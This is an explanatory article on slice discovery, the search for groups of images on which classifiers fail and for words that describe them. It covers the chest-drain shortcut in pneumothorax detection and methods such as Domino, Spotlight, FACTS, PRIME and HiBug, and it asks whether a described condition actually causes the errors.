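# Describing where image classifiers fail in words, and testing whether the described conditions cause the errors

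## What is an error slice, and why describe it in words?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "boat", "melanoma" or "collapsed lung". Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test pictures it labels correctly. But a classifier with 95% accuracy can still fail on nearly every picture taken at night if the test set contains few night scenes. Researchers have built algorithms that search a classifier's mistakes for groups like this one, a task they call slice discovery. Some of these algorithms also describe each group in a short phrase, such as "taken at night", "blurry" or "low contrast". The developer then has to test whether the description holds on new pictures, and whether the condition it names causes the errors or only occurs alongside them.

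### The chest drain

The field's standard example comes from radiology. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows clearly on an X-ray.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a neural network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest films from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothoraces) it had missed were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then labeled each pneumothorax in the test set "drain" or "no drain", and the team scored the two groups separately. They used the AUC (also written AUROC), which is the probability that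 the classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased film a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The network scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without.

Four in five pneumothorax cases in the test set had a chest drain, so the overall figure mostly measured performance on already-treated patients. These patients need the classifier least, because a pneumothorax is usually benign once treated but can kill if it isn't.

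That network is old, but newer models have the same problem. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six newer models and found that five did better on pneumothoraces with drains than on those without, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a precision-based score. The sixth could barely detect pneumothorax. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a network on films in which three quarters of the patients with pneumothorax had a drain and most healthy patients did not. They then tested it only on pneumothorax patients without a drain and healthy patients with one. The AUC was 0.23, far below 0.5, which means the network usually ranked the healthy patient with a drain above the sick patient without one.

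*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports what appears to be a milder effect, with an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This is weak evidence that the model ignores drains. The test set also splits the healthy films by drain, and if each AUC compares films within one group, any tendency to score films with drains higher largely cancels out. The drain labels for the healthy films also came from another network, and three of the five films that the team checked by eye had a drain despite a "no drain" label.

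### Slices, gaps and coherence

A *slice* is a set of images that share a describable property, such as "boats at night". (In medical imaging, the word usually means a cross-section of a three-dimensional scan, as Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) note in *Slicing Through Bias*.) An *error slice* is a slice on which the classifier is wrong clearly more often than on comparable images. The *performance gap* is the classifier's accuracy on the comparison images minus its accuracy on the slice.

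Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, a paper that introduced a slice discovery method of the same name, give the formal version. Let $h$ be the classifier, $X$ an image and $Y$ its true label. Let $S$ equal 1 for images in the slice and 0 for the rest, and let $\ell$ be a score that is higher when the prediction is better. The classifier shows degraded performance on the slice if

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid S=1] \;<\; \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid S=0]-\epsilon .$$

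The average score in an error slice is lower than the average score outside it by more than a margin $\epsilon$. The user chooses the margin to suit the application. Eyuboglu and colleagues used accuracy as the score and a margin of ten percentage points.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 pictures of boats, 900 taken by day and 100 at night, and the classifier labels 95% of the day pictures and 60% of the night pictures correctly. Overall accuracy is 91.5%, which seems good, but the performance gap between day and night pictures is 35 points, much larger than the margin.

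The result depends on which images the slice is compared with. Read literally, the inequality compares boats at night with everything else in the test set, including cats and teapots. If boats are hard to recognise at any hour, part of the gap has nothing to do with night. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, avoid this by comparing images of the same class with and without the property. Fairness audits face the same problem. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that an apparent gap between groups of patients may reflect which diseases each group has, so it samples the same mix of findings and labels for every group.

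Besides a large gap, Eyuboglu and colleagues require *coherence*, the degree to which the images in a slice fit one description that a person can understand. Without coherence, a slice could simply be the set of all the classifier's mistakes, on which its accuracy is zero, and this would not help anyone predict which new images it will get wrong. A physician can understand a slice described as "collapsed lungs without a drain", but not a cluster of forty misread films with no common feature.

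### What a phrase is good for

Image collections rarely list every property of each image, so sorting a spreadsheet usually won't find the error slices. A hospital's records may give a patient's age and sex and the angle of the X-ray, but many chest X-ray datasets have no column for drains. Eyuboglu and colleagues call slices defined by such unrecorded properties "hidden", meaning that no metadata labels them and no simple rule extracts them from the pixels.

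Some error slices stay hidden even when people look for them. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) grouped chest films only by how the signal in each film divides between coarse and fine detail. This profile reflects sharpness and sensor noise, and clinical logs don't record it. The classifier's AUC varied up to nearly twice as much across these groups as across random groups with the same sizes and the same share of diseased films.

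The older way to look for such failures is to study heat maps and browse misclassified images. A heat map colours the regions of one image that most influenced the classifier's output. Eyuboglu and colleagues object that this procedure is slow and invites confirmation bias, since people tend to see the pattern they already suspect. Heat maps are also poorly suited to the drain case, because the misclassified patients have no drain and a heat map cannot colour a tube that isn't in the image. Someone browsing the misclassified images could see that the tube is missing, but would still have to notice that the images have this in common.

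A phrase that describes an error slice can be checked against the images. Olesen and colleagues did such a check while studying a classifier for atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue. After looking over the groups of films on which the classifier did best and worst, they suspected that heart monitor cables affected its performance. They drew 100 films at random from each group and counted how many showed cables. Among patients without the disease, cables appeared in 95% of the sampled films from the worst group and 10% of those from the best. Among patients with the disease, cables appeared in 50% of the sampled films from the worst group and 99% of those from the best. This is the pattern to expect from a classifier that treats cables as a sign of disease. Once the team had the word "cables", they needed only a few hundred labels to do the count.

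A developer can also use a phrase to decide what data to collect. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, a plain-language account of Domino, describes an audit of how well a widely used classifier recognises cars. Two of the slices it found were photos taken from inside a car and photos of racing cars. Once a slice has a name, a developer can easily request more training pictures of that kind. Whether this is worth doing depends on how the classifier will be used. A maker of self-driving cars may not care about interiors, while a sports broadcaster would care a great deal about racing cars. Similarly, a children's hospital can decline to install a diagnostic model that does badly on young patients, if someone has described the failure that way.

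### How a computer matches pictures to phrases

Most methods that produce such phrases rely on a *joint image-text embedding*. An embedding turns an input into a vector, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space. A joint embedding places images and phrases in the same space, with matching pairs close together.

The best-known example is CLIP, from Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021). It has two networks, one for images and one for text, trained together on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet to predict which caption belongs to which picture. Later systems changed the data and the training objective, but *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) lists OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2 among the successors that keep the two-network design.

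The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose a photo has the vector (3, 4), the phrase "a boat at night" has (4, 3), and "a boat at noon" has (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5, so the similarity is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 for the first phrase and (12 − 12)/25 = 0 for the second. The photo therefore matches "a boat at night" much better. CLIP scales every vector to length 1, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains, so the division is unnecessary.

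The same arithmetic works on a group of photos. If you average the vectors of the misclassified photos and compare the average with a long list of candidate phrases, the nearest phrase is a first guess at a description of the group. Domino uses a refined version of this method.

CLIP can only score phrases that someone supplies. Here, a *vision-language model* means a model that takes images and text and can also generate text, such as a caption or an answer to a question about a picture, though many papers apply the term to CLIP as well. In the typical design, as Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, an image network extracts features and a text network turns those features and the user's prompt into sentences. Li and colleagues also note a weakness of learning from paired text: where radiology reports are generic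 or incomplete, the image network may simplify what it encodes to match them and lose subtle differences between images. A property that captions seldom mention may therefore be hard to recover as a phrase.

### Where error slices come from

Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed published failures and sorted them by origin into three types.

Some slices are *rare* in the training data. Training adjusts a network to reduce its total error, and a kind of picture that makes up 1% of a class contributes so little to the total that the network may never learn it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found, for example, that a hip-fracture detector caught 98.1% of fractures overall but 91.1% of cervical fractures, which made up 13% of the cases.

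*Correlation* slices arise when the label tends to occur with another feature of the image and the network learns that feature instead. Errors then appear on images that have only one of the two. In the chest drain example, the classifier misses collapsed lungs without a drain and raises false alarms on healthy lungs with one. Similarly, some skin cancer detectors came to rely on the purple ink that dermatologists use to mark suspicious spots.

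In a *noisy label* slice, the training labels are wrong unusually often. Annotators may disagree about whether a hot dog is a sandwich, or a labelling rule may give wrong labels to films from one scanner. If the test labels are wrong in the same way, some of the classifier's apparent errors will be correct answers.

The remedy depends on the type of slice. More pictures help with a rare slice, a slice caused by a correlation needs examples where the correlation doesn't hold, and noisy labels need relabelling. A phrase like "photos taken at night" could describe a slice of any type, so it isn't enough by itself to choose a remedy.

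The scheme also leaves out a cause of error that matters for blur and low contrast. All three origins are faults in the training data, but a blurred picture may be hard to classify simply because it has lost the necessary detail. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had listed "subtle discriminative features" as a separate reason for failure, which comes closer to describing this problem.

### "More common in" and "because of"

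Even the drain case, the most familiar in the field, needs careful interpretation, because patients with and without a drain also differ in other ways. If untreated pneumothoraces tend to be smaller, a classifier could miss them because of their size, even if it doesn't use drains as a cue. Size would then be a *confounder*, a third property that is correlated with the reported condition and itself changes the error rate.

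Two studies make size an unlikely explanation. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, recorded the size of each pneumothorax in films from a Munich hospital. Among one-sided cases, about 40% were under a centimetre wide whether or not the patient had a tube. Even so, one of the study's networks reached an AUC of 0.767 with tubes and 0.601 without. Li and colleagues looked only at the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces, using a simple classifier on top of each of eight pretrained image networks. Most of the eight models did well when a tube was present, and the best caught 96.7% of the cases, but none did better than guessing when there was no tube.

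That accounts for size, but the two groups might still differ in other ways, such as how ill the patients were or what other equipment lay on the bed.

A description can also be accurate without identifying the cause of the errors. Earlier work had found that pneumothorax classifiers perform differently on men and women, and anatomy was an obvious possible explanation. Olesen and colleagues found the same difference in one large dataset, but it was no longer statistically significant when they built a test set in which men and women had chest drains equally often. "Performance differs by sex" was true of the original test set, but the difference in how often men and women had drains seems to explain most of the gap.

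Blur raises the same problem. Errors can be more common among the blurry images in a collection even if blur doesn't cause them. Photos taken at night, for example, are often both blurred and dark, so a classifier that fails only on darkness will still make more errors on blurry photos. If blur does cause errors, sharpening a single picture and changing nothing else should make the model less likely to misclassify it. The spectral groups that Halimi and colleagues found show only that errors are more common on films with certain profiles. That is enough to decide which films a radiologist should read again, but a hospital thinking of buying a sharper scanner to reduce the errors needs to know whether blur causes them.

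## How do methods that group the errors first arrive at a description?

Domino (2022) was the first slice discovery method to describe its findings in words, and later researchers often use it as a baseline. It embeds the images, groups those that look alike and share a kind of error, and then looks up a phrase for each group, so the phrase doesn't affect the grouping.

### How Domino forms a group

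Domino needs labelled images and the classifier's prediction for each one, but it doesn't need access to the classifier's internals. It needs images that the classifier didn't train on, because a large network classifies almost all of its training images correctly, which leaves few errors to study.

The first step turns each image $x_i$ into a CLIP vector $z_i$. CLIP was trained on images from the web and is likely to represent X-rays poorly, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a similar pair of networks for chest X-rays, using 89,651 X-rays and their radiology reports.

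The second step fits a mixture model, which assumes that the data come from several overlapping groups and estimates how likely each image is to belong to each group. An ordinary mixture model would use only the vectors, and would put boats at night together whether or not the classifier recognised them. Domino's version also uses the true labels $y_i$ and the predictions $h(x_i)$. Each group $j$ has a typical vector with some spread around it, a mix of true labels, and a mix of predictions. The fit chooses all these quantities, along with the groups' sizes, to maximise the log-likelihood

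$$L=\sum_i\log\sum_j s_j\,f_j(z_i)\,\bigl[a_j(y_i)\,b_j(h(x_i))\bigr]^{\gamma}.$$

Here $s_j$ is the share of the data in group $j$, $f_j$ measures how well the image's vector fits the group, and $a_j$ and $b_j$ are how common the image's true label and the classifier's prediction are in that group. Expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure, alternates between estimating which images belong to which group and updating each group's parameters.

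The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to appearance. Suppose the classifier missed a boat in a photo taken at night, and the photo could go into either of two groups of equal size that contain only boats. Group A consists of night scenes, and the photo's vector fits it 100 times better than it fits group B. But the classifier misses 20% of the boats in A and 80% of those in B. With $\gamma=1$, the odds are 100 to 4 that the photo belongs to A. With $\gamma=10$, the factor of 4 in favour of B becomes $4^{10}$, about a million, and the odds are roughly 10,000 to 1 that the photo belongs to B. A high $\gamma$ therefore gives groups full of errors that may have little else in common, and a low $\gamma$ gives groups that look alike but may contain few errors. Eyuboglu and colleagues used 10. They advise users to lower it when the slices seem incoherent and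 to raise it when the classifier does well on them, so the setting depends partly on the user's visual judgement.

They had also tried appending each image's loss (a number that is large when the classifier gives the right answer a low probability) to its vector and running ordinary clustering. This simpler method often failed to find the error slices, probably because one extra number has little effect in a vector of hundreds.

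Domino fits 25 groups and keeps those where the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of true labels. In a group of missed boats, every label is "boat" and no prediction is, so the difference is as large as it can be. However, a group of half missed boats and half false alarms would have 50% boats among its labels and 50% among its predictions, so the difference would be zero even though every prediction was wrong. This is one reason to want groups with a single type of error, which Domino encourages by starting each group from one combination of true label and prediction, such as "boat, classified as not a boat".

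Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues report in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* that the classifier in the car audit mentioned earlier made 155 errors on 50,000 pictures, and that some of these errors were mistakes in the labels. For this audit they fitted 60 groups, raised $\gamma$ to 40 and kept ten groups. The slice of car interiors had 15 images. Other slices showed off-road driving, vintage trucks and police vehicles, and the pictures in one slice seemed to have nothing in common.

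### How Domino finds the phrase

Domino picks its descriptions from a list prepared in advance. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, Eyuboglu and colleagues wrote about thirty templates, such as "a photo of a … woman", had a language model fill the blanks in 100,000 ways, and kept the 10,000 most natural results. For ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, they put each of the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia after "a photo of". For chest X-rays, they used 159,830 passages from physicians' reports. Domino can only return descriptions on its list, so with the ImageNet list it could return "night" but not "at night in the rain".

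To choose from the list, Domino averages the vectors of the images in a slice, counting each image in proportion to its membership. It then subtracts the average vector of the slice's most common class, and returns the phrase $t$ whose vector has the highest dot product with the result:

$$\arg\max_{t}\; z_t\cdot\left(\bar z_{\text{slice}}-\bar z_{\text{class}}\right).$$

(The dot product is cosine similarity without the division by the vectors' lengths.)

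A two-dimensional example shows why Domino needs to subtract the class average. Let "boat" have the vector (1, 0) and "night" the vector (0, 1). Suppose the missed boats average (0.8, 0.5) and all boats average (0.8, 0.1). Without the subtraction, "boat" scores 0.8 and "night" scores 0.5, so Domino would choose "boat" as the description. Subtracting the class average leaves (0, 0.4), so "boat" scores 0, "night" scores 0.4, and Domino chooses "night".

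The subtraction removes what the slice shares with its class but keeps everything that sets the slice apart. If we add a third direction for "harbour", and the missed boats average 0.6 on it while all boats average 0.1, "harbour" scores 0.5 and beats "night", even if the classifier recognises boats in harbours well by day. The score measures how much the slice differs from its class in each direction, so a high score for "harbour" doesn't show that harbours cause the errors.

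### Searching for one bad region

Domino's mixture model took its inspiration from an earlier method, which d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, describe as shining a light on the region where a model does worst. Spotlight doesn't divide up the whole dataset. It looks for a single ball-shaped region with a high average loss, and it looks in the classifier's own last hidden layer, the vector that the network computes just before it chooses a label. An image with vector $x_i$ gets the weight

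$$k_i=\max\left(1-\tau\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2,\;0\right),$$

which is 1 at the centre $\mu$ and falls to 0 at the edge. A larger $\tau$ makes the ball smaller. The algorithm starts with a ball that covers the whole dataset, then moves and shrinks it to maximise the weighted average loss $\sum_i k_i\ell_i/\sum_i k_i$.

The total weight $\sum_i k_i$ must stay above a minimum, because otherwise the ball could shrink to the single image with the highest loss. For images, d'Eon and colleagues settled on a minimum of 2% of the dataset, because much smaller spotlights showed no common theme and much larger ones covered too much. To find another region, they multiply each loss by $1-k_i/\max_j k_j$, which reduces the losses of images already in the spotlight, and search again.

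Spotlight doesn't produce words, so a person has to look at the pictures and name the pattern. For a classifier that guessed gender from faces, the team recognised side views, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, dark-skinned faces in poor light, and Asian faces. Dark-skinned faces in poor light combine two conditions, and a person can't tell which one causes the errors by looking at the pictures. For a pneumonia classifier, the team noticed X-rays with a letter "R" at the side and X-rays with very high contrast. Both patterns were also fairly easy to see by sorting the X-rays by loss. The team had no training in radiology, so they couldn't say what the X-rays in each of the other groups had in common, if anything.

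The choice of space also affects which groups a method can find, because a classifier's hidden layer encodes what the classifier has learned to use. D'Eon and colleagues point out that a network that tells land birds from water birds by the background would encode mostly backgrounds, so a spotlight in that space would have trouble isolating a type of bird. Spotlight also identifies errors by their loss alone. The loss is the same when a classifier misses a boat as when it reports a nonexistent one with equal confidence, so Spotlight can put both kinds of error in one group.

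### Separating right from wrong with a straight cut

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, avoided the classifier's own layer for another reason. A network that has memorised its training images gives the difficult ones unusual vectors, unlike those of similar unseen images. Their method uses CLIP's space, as Domino does, but replaces the clusters with a single flat boundary.

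For each class, they train a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that looks for the flat boundary leaving the widest margin between two sets of points. One set is the images that the original classifier got right, and the other is those it got wrong. The boundary gives every image a score $w\cdot x+b$, and the images with the lowest scores are the ones most typical of the errors. To put this into words, they take a plain reference caption $r$, such as "a photo of a cat", and a list of more specific captions $c$, such as "a photo of a white cat on the grass". They score what each caption adds,

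$$w\cdot\frac{c-r}{\lVert c-r\rVert}+b,$$

and the caption with the lowest score describes the hard images. In a deliberately weak classifier of small pictures, the hard cases included white cats on grass and black dogs, and the easy ones included brown cats indoors.

Like Domino, this method subtracts the generic part of the description, but on the text side. More importantly, it looks for properties that match the difference between the errors and the correct answers, whereas Domino can pick a property because it distinguishes a group from the rest of its class. "Harbour" would therefore lose its advantage if the classifier also got plenty of harbour scenes right. The boundary's accuracy on held-out images is also useful, because low accuracy suggests that the errors have no simple pattern to describe. However, one boundary gives only one pattern per class, while Domino can find several.

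Jain and colleagues compared captions from the two methods on a classifier that judged whether a face was old or young. They had trained it on four times as many old men as old women, and four times as many young women as young men. For one slice, Domino's top phrases were "a photo of her debut album", "a photo of carole lombard" and "a photo of tina turner". Jain and colleagues attribute this to Domino choosing whichever phrase is closest to the slice's average. The source of the candidate phrases probably matters too. Domino's came from a language model, while Jain and colleagues built theirs from the attributes recorded for the portraits, so their method could not have returned an actress's name.

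Their own captions also need some interpretation. For the class "old", the top caption for the hard images was "a photo of a young woman who has an oval face", although every image in that class is labelled "old". The caption describes the direction from the faces the classifier gets right towards those it gets wrong, so it doesn't have to be true of any particular face.

They also studied a classifier for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Among patients without the condition, the films that the boundary marked as hardest looked blurrier and less bright. The films also differed in how staff had taken them. The clearest chest films require a patient who is well enough to stand. Otherwise, staff usually send the beam through the chest from front to back. Front-to-back films made up 38% of the films without effusion, 55% of the classifier's errors among them, and 60% of those the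 boundary flagged. "Blurry" would have been a fair description of the hardest films, but the classifier may have been relying on the patient's position or something else associated with it.

### Exaggerating the fault before looking for it

A classifier that relies on a shortcut can still memorise the training images where the shortcut fails, which makes those images hard to pick out. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by making the classifier worse. It considers only correlation slices, such as birds away from grass when most training pictures of birds show grass.

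FACTS first trains a version of the network with very heavy weight decay, a penalty on large weights that pushes the network towards simple rules. The simplest rule is often the shortcut. On pictures in which each class usually appeared in one setting, the gap in accuracy between typical and atypical training images was 0.001 for a normally trained network and 0.23 for one trained with heavy weight decay.

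FACTS then fits a separate mixture model for each class. This model resembles Domino's, but it uses the weakened network's scores for all classes, not just its final prediction. It can therefore still group an image with the untypical ones if the network labelled it correctly but with low confidence.

To compare the methods, the researchers planted slices and measured precision at 10, the share of the top ten images in the best-matching group that belong to the planted slice. In the hardest setting, with five planted slices per class, FACTS scored 0.62, Domino 0.27 and the straight-cut method 0.19. The straight-cut method was at a disadvantage because it can return only one slice per class. On two easier datasets, FACTS tied with Domino. When the researchers gave FACTS only the classifier's final predictions, its score in the hardest setting fell to 0.38, which suggests that much of the gain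 comes from the classifier's fuller scores.

These figures measure how well FACTS groups images but not how well it names the groups. The groups reflect the mistakes of the deliberately weakened network, so a developer has to check that the original classifier also fails on them.

To name the groups, Yenamandra and colleagues borrowed a technique that Kim and colleagues had proposed in 2023 for describing a classifier's biases. It runs a captioning model on the misclassified images and extracts the keywords that recur in the captions, so nobody has to prepare a list of possible names beforehand. This gave names such as "birds: water" and "birds: sunset". But the names now depend on what the captioning model tends to mention. If its captions rarely mention blur, "blurred" is unlikely to become a keyword even when many of the misclassified images are blurred. Yenamandra and colleagues themselves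 object that methods of this kind don't control for biases in the outside model they depend on.

### Making coherence part of the search

All these methods date from 2021 to 2023. At the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* by Yu, Zou and colleagues argued that earlier methods had pursued coherence only indirectly. Clustering tends to group similar images, but these methods did not measure how coherent each slice was, because no available measure worked without slice labels.

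Their measure, *manifold compactness*, starts by linking every image to its $k$ nearest neighbours in CLIP's space. Let $q_{ij}$ be 1 if image $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of image $i$, and 0 otherwise. For a slice $S$,

$$MC(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j\in S}q_{ij},$$

which is the average number of an image's nearest neighbours that belong to the same slice. If each image has ten links and on average eight of them stay inside the slice, the compactness is 8.

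Variance, which measures how widely the vectors scatter around their average, is a more familiar choice. Yu and colleagues tested both measures on the celebrity portraits by moving from broad slices to narrower ones inside them, for example from all blond people to blond men. A narrower slice should be more coherent, and compactness rose every time, but the variance sometimes got worse.

The search gives each image a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and solves

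$$\max_{w}\;\sum_i w_i\ell_i+\lambda\sum_{i,j}w_iw_jq_{ij}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_i w_i\le\alpha n .$$

The first term is larger when the chosen images have a high loss, and the second is larger when they are neighbours of one another. The setting $\lambda$ balances the two, much as $\gamma$ does in Domino, and $\alpha$ caps the slice at a fixed share of the $n$ images. The images with the highest weights form the slice. To find another slice, the user removes these images and runs the search again.

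On 886 test cases that the Domino team built with planted slices, the new method reached a precision at 10 of 47% for correlation slices, 61% for rare slices and 61% for noisy-label slices. Domino, which came second, reached 36%, 53% and 52%. The new method also had the highest compactness, but this is weaker evidence because the method maximises compactness.

The method's slices also look more uniform. For a classifier of hair colour, the sampled images from the method's slice of blond people all showed men. The classifier was 34% accurate on that slice and 76% accurate on blond people overall. Domino's slice had almost the same accuracy, 35%, but mixed men and women. Because the method needs only a loss for each image, it also works on object detectors. For a detector trained on driving scenes, it found slices of pedestrians and of traffic lights whose sampled images were all night scenes.

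Yu and colleagues arrived at the descriptions "male" and "night" by looking at the pictures, as the Spotlight team had done five years earlier. In an experiment on online comments, they instead gave ChatGPT ten comments from a slice and ten from the whole class, asked for the main difference, and checked the answer against the comments. A more coherent slice should be easier to name, but the search still returns only a set of images.

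### The phrase is only the nearest one

All these methods form each group before anyone knows whether a phrase fits it. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2024) report in *PRIME* that methods that cluster images before describing them often produce poor descriptions and groups whose images don't belong together.

Picking the highest score always returns a description, even for a slice with no common theme, and that description may not fit any of the images. Suppose that, after the subtraction, half the images in a slice have the vector (1, 0), which matches "snow", and the other half have (0, 1), which matches "night". Their average is (0.5, 0.5). "Snow" and "night" each score 0.5, but "a snowy night", at about (0.71, 0.71), scores 0.71 and is chosen, even though none of the images shows a snowy night.

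A phrase can fit every image in the slice without describing a weakness of the classifier. Suppose Domino groups 40 missed boats, all photographed at night, and returns "night". The test set may contain another 400 boats at night that the classifier recognised, which the mixture model put into other groups because their predictions were different. The classifier's accuracy on boats at night would then be 91%, although its accuracy on the slice is zero. The grouping step selected those 40 images partly because they were errors, so the low accuracy within the group isn't evidence that the phrase describes a weakness. A fair test requires collecting images by the phrase alone and measuring the classifier's accuracy on them.

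Jain and colleagues ran a version of this test. They took the images closest to each caption in CLIP's embedding space, whether or not the classifier had labeled them correctly, and found that the classifier was less accurate on images near the "hard" captions than on images near the "easy" ones. But they averaged the result over all the classes, so it supports the captions as a set, and a developer with a single caption for one class still has to test it.

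## How do methods that start from words find the failing groups?

A second family of methods starts with a list of describable properties, such as "night" or "snow", marks which images have each property, and then computes the classifier's accuracy on each group. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) calls this order "tag-then-slice" and Domino's reverse order "slice-then-tag".

Starting from words avoids the problem of the 40 missed boats. A method that starts from the word "night" also counts the 400 boats at night that the classifier recognised, so it measures accuracy on boats at night in general. But the method can only find groups whose descriptions are already on its list.

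### Searching combinations of tags

PRIME, a 2024 method by Rezaei and colleagues, gets its words from a tagging model, which lists the objects, colours, actions and settings it detects in a picture. For a photo of a fox, the tags might be "orange", "grass", "trees" and "walking". For each class, PRIME pools the tags that occur, drops the rare ones, and tries every combination of up to four. With 100 tags there are about four million combinations, but most describe too few images to matter.

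Let $A(T)$ be the classifier's accuracy on the images of a class that have every tag in the combination $T$, let $n(T)$ be the number of these images, and let $A_c$ be the accuracy on the whole class. PRIME reports $T$ if

$$n(T)\ge s,\qquad A(T)\le A_c-a,\qquad A(T\setminus\{t\})\ge A(T)+b\ \text{ for every tag } t \text{ in } T.$$

The first condition requires enough images, and the second requires a large drop in accuracy. In the main experiment, $s$ was 30 images and $a$ was 30 percentage points. The third condition removes redundant tags by requiring that the group become easier if any tag in the combination is dropped. The margin $b$ was 10 points for pairs, 5 for triples and 2.5 for sets of four.

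For example, an animal classifier was 86% accurate on apes but 42% on pictures tagged "black", "hang" and "branch". On unseen pictures, its accuracy was 41% with all three tags, 55% to 56% with any two, and 69% to 73% with any one. A search of single tags would have missed most of this drop.

On 88,400 pictures in 17 animal classes, the search took under five minutes and returned 132 tag combinations, 96 of them with two or more tags. For about 86% of the 132, accuracy was still at least 25 points lower on unseen pictures. Rezaei and colleagues also ran Domino on these classes, and its phrases for foxes included "a photo of the titanic sinking" and "a photo of oil shale". PRIME described one group as foxes in dry grass, on which the classifier was 48% accurate.

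The third condition only compares groups of existing pictures, so it does not test cause. For example, black apes that hang from branches may mostly belong to one species, and the classifier may have trouble with that species in any pose.

The tags also need interpretation. A tag describes the whole picture, so "white" in a picture of a fox could refer to the fox or to a wall behind it. For the class "cat", the failing combinations included "bengal tiger" with "walk", which suggests that some pictures labelled "cat" show tigers and that this may be a noisy-label slice. PRIME looks only for tags whose presence lowers accuracy, so it couldn't report an absence such as "no chest drain".

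### Asking a language model what to look for

A general tagging model may leave out conditions that matter for a particular task. *HiBug* (Chen, Li and Xu, 2023) uses a language model to list attributes suited to the task. For a classifier that judges whether a person is wearing lipstick, the user asks ChatGPT for attributes that describe human appearance and gets a list such as gender, age and hair colour. HiBug then uses BLIP, a vision-language model, to answer questions about a varied sample of the pictures and so collect the possible values of each attribute. BLIP assigns one value per attribute to every picture, and HiBug computes the classifier's accuracy for each value or combination of values.

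In a test with planted correlations, HiBug named the right attribute in 84.9% of 457 cases and the exact feature or a synonym in 72.6%. Chen and colleagues compare this with about 20% for Domino, but that figure isn't a success rate. It is the product of Domino's precision at 10 (50%) and how often its descriptions were correct (41%), and precision at 10 isn't the probability of finding a slice.

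HiBug's attributes mostly described the main object. Its successor, HiBug2, also covers the background and the image as a whole, including its resolution, noise, lighting and sharpness. GPT, the language model it uses, compares pairs of images from the dataset and names attributes on which they differ. It also answers questions about the task, such as which features could make two similar classes hard to tell apart. GPT then writes a list of possible tags for each attribute, checks a sample of images to add any that are missing, and assigns every image one tag from each list. For a picture of a white van, the tags included "background clutter: high" and "image sharpness: high".

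Longer lists make the search harder. With 72 attributes of five tags each, there are about 7.5 million combinations of three attributes. HiBug2 shortens the search by using the fact that adding a tag can never make a group larger. If only eight pictures are both "white" and "indoors", any combination that adds tags to those two will also fall below the minimum of ten pictures, so the search skips it. The search can't skip a group for having high accuracy, because that group can contain a small subgroup with very poor accuracy. For combinations of four attributes, this search ran about 510 times faster than checking every combination. A final step removes any group on which the classifier does better than on the broader group that contains it.

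Chen and colleagues tried HiBug2 on ImageNet pictures of five kinds of bear, including teddy bears, with 850 pictures of each. They counted a group as an error slice if a model's accuracy on it was at least 20 points below its overall accuracy. Using combinations of three attributes, they found 1,086 error slices for the small standard network ResNet-18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP. One of ResNet-18's slices contained white teddy bears that weren't holding anything, which the network confused with polar bears. BLIP tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when a man-made object, such as a zoo fence, was in view.

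These slices overlap heavily. ResNet-18 has 1,086 slices of at least ten pictures each, drawn from only 4,250 pictures, so each picture belongs to more than two slices on average. When the team trained ResNet-18 further on 20 new pictures of white, sitting teddy bears, its accuracy also rose slightly on slices that shared either the "white" or the "sitting" tag. They concluded that separate error slices don't necessarily correspond to separate faults.

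Because the groups don't depend on the classifier, a developer can compare several classifiers on the same groups. For four object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them, the tenth of groups on which each did worst overlapped by 86% on average. For the three bear classifiers, the overlap was 31%. Chen and colleagues infer that the detectors fail on pictures that are inherently hard, while the classifiers' failures depend more on their training data. This is plausible, but three of the four detectors had also learned from the same dataset, while only ResNet-18 among the classifiers had trained on ImageNet.

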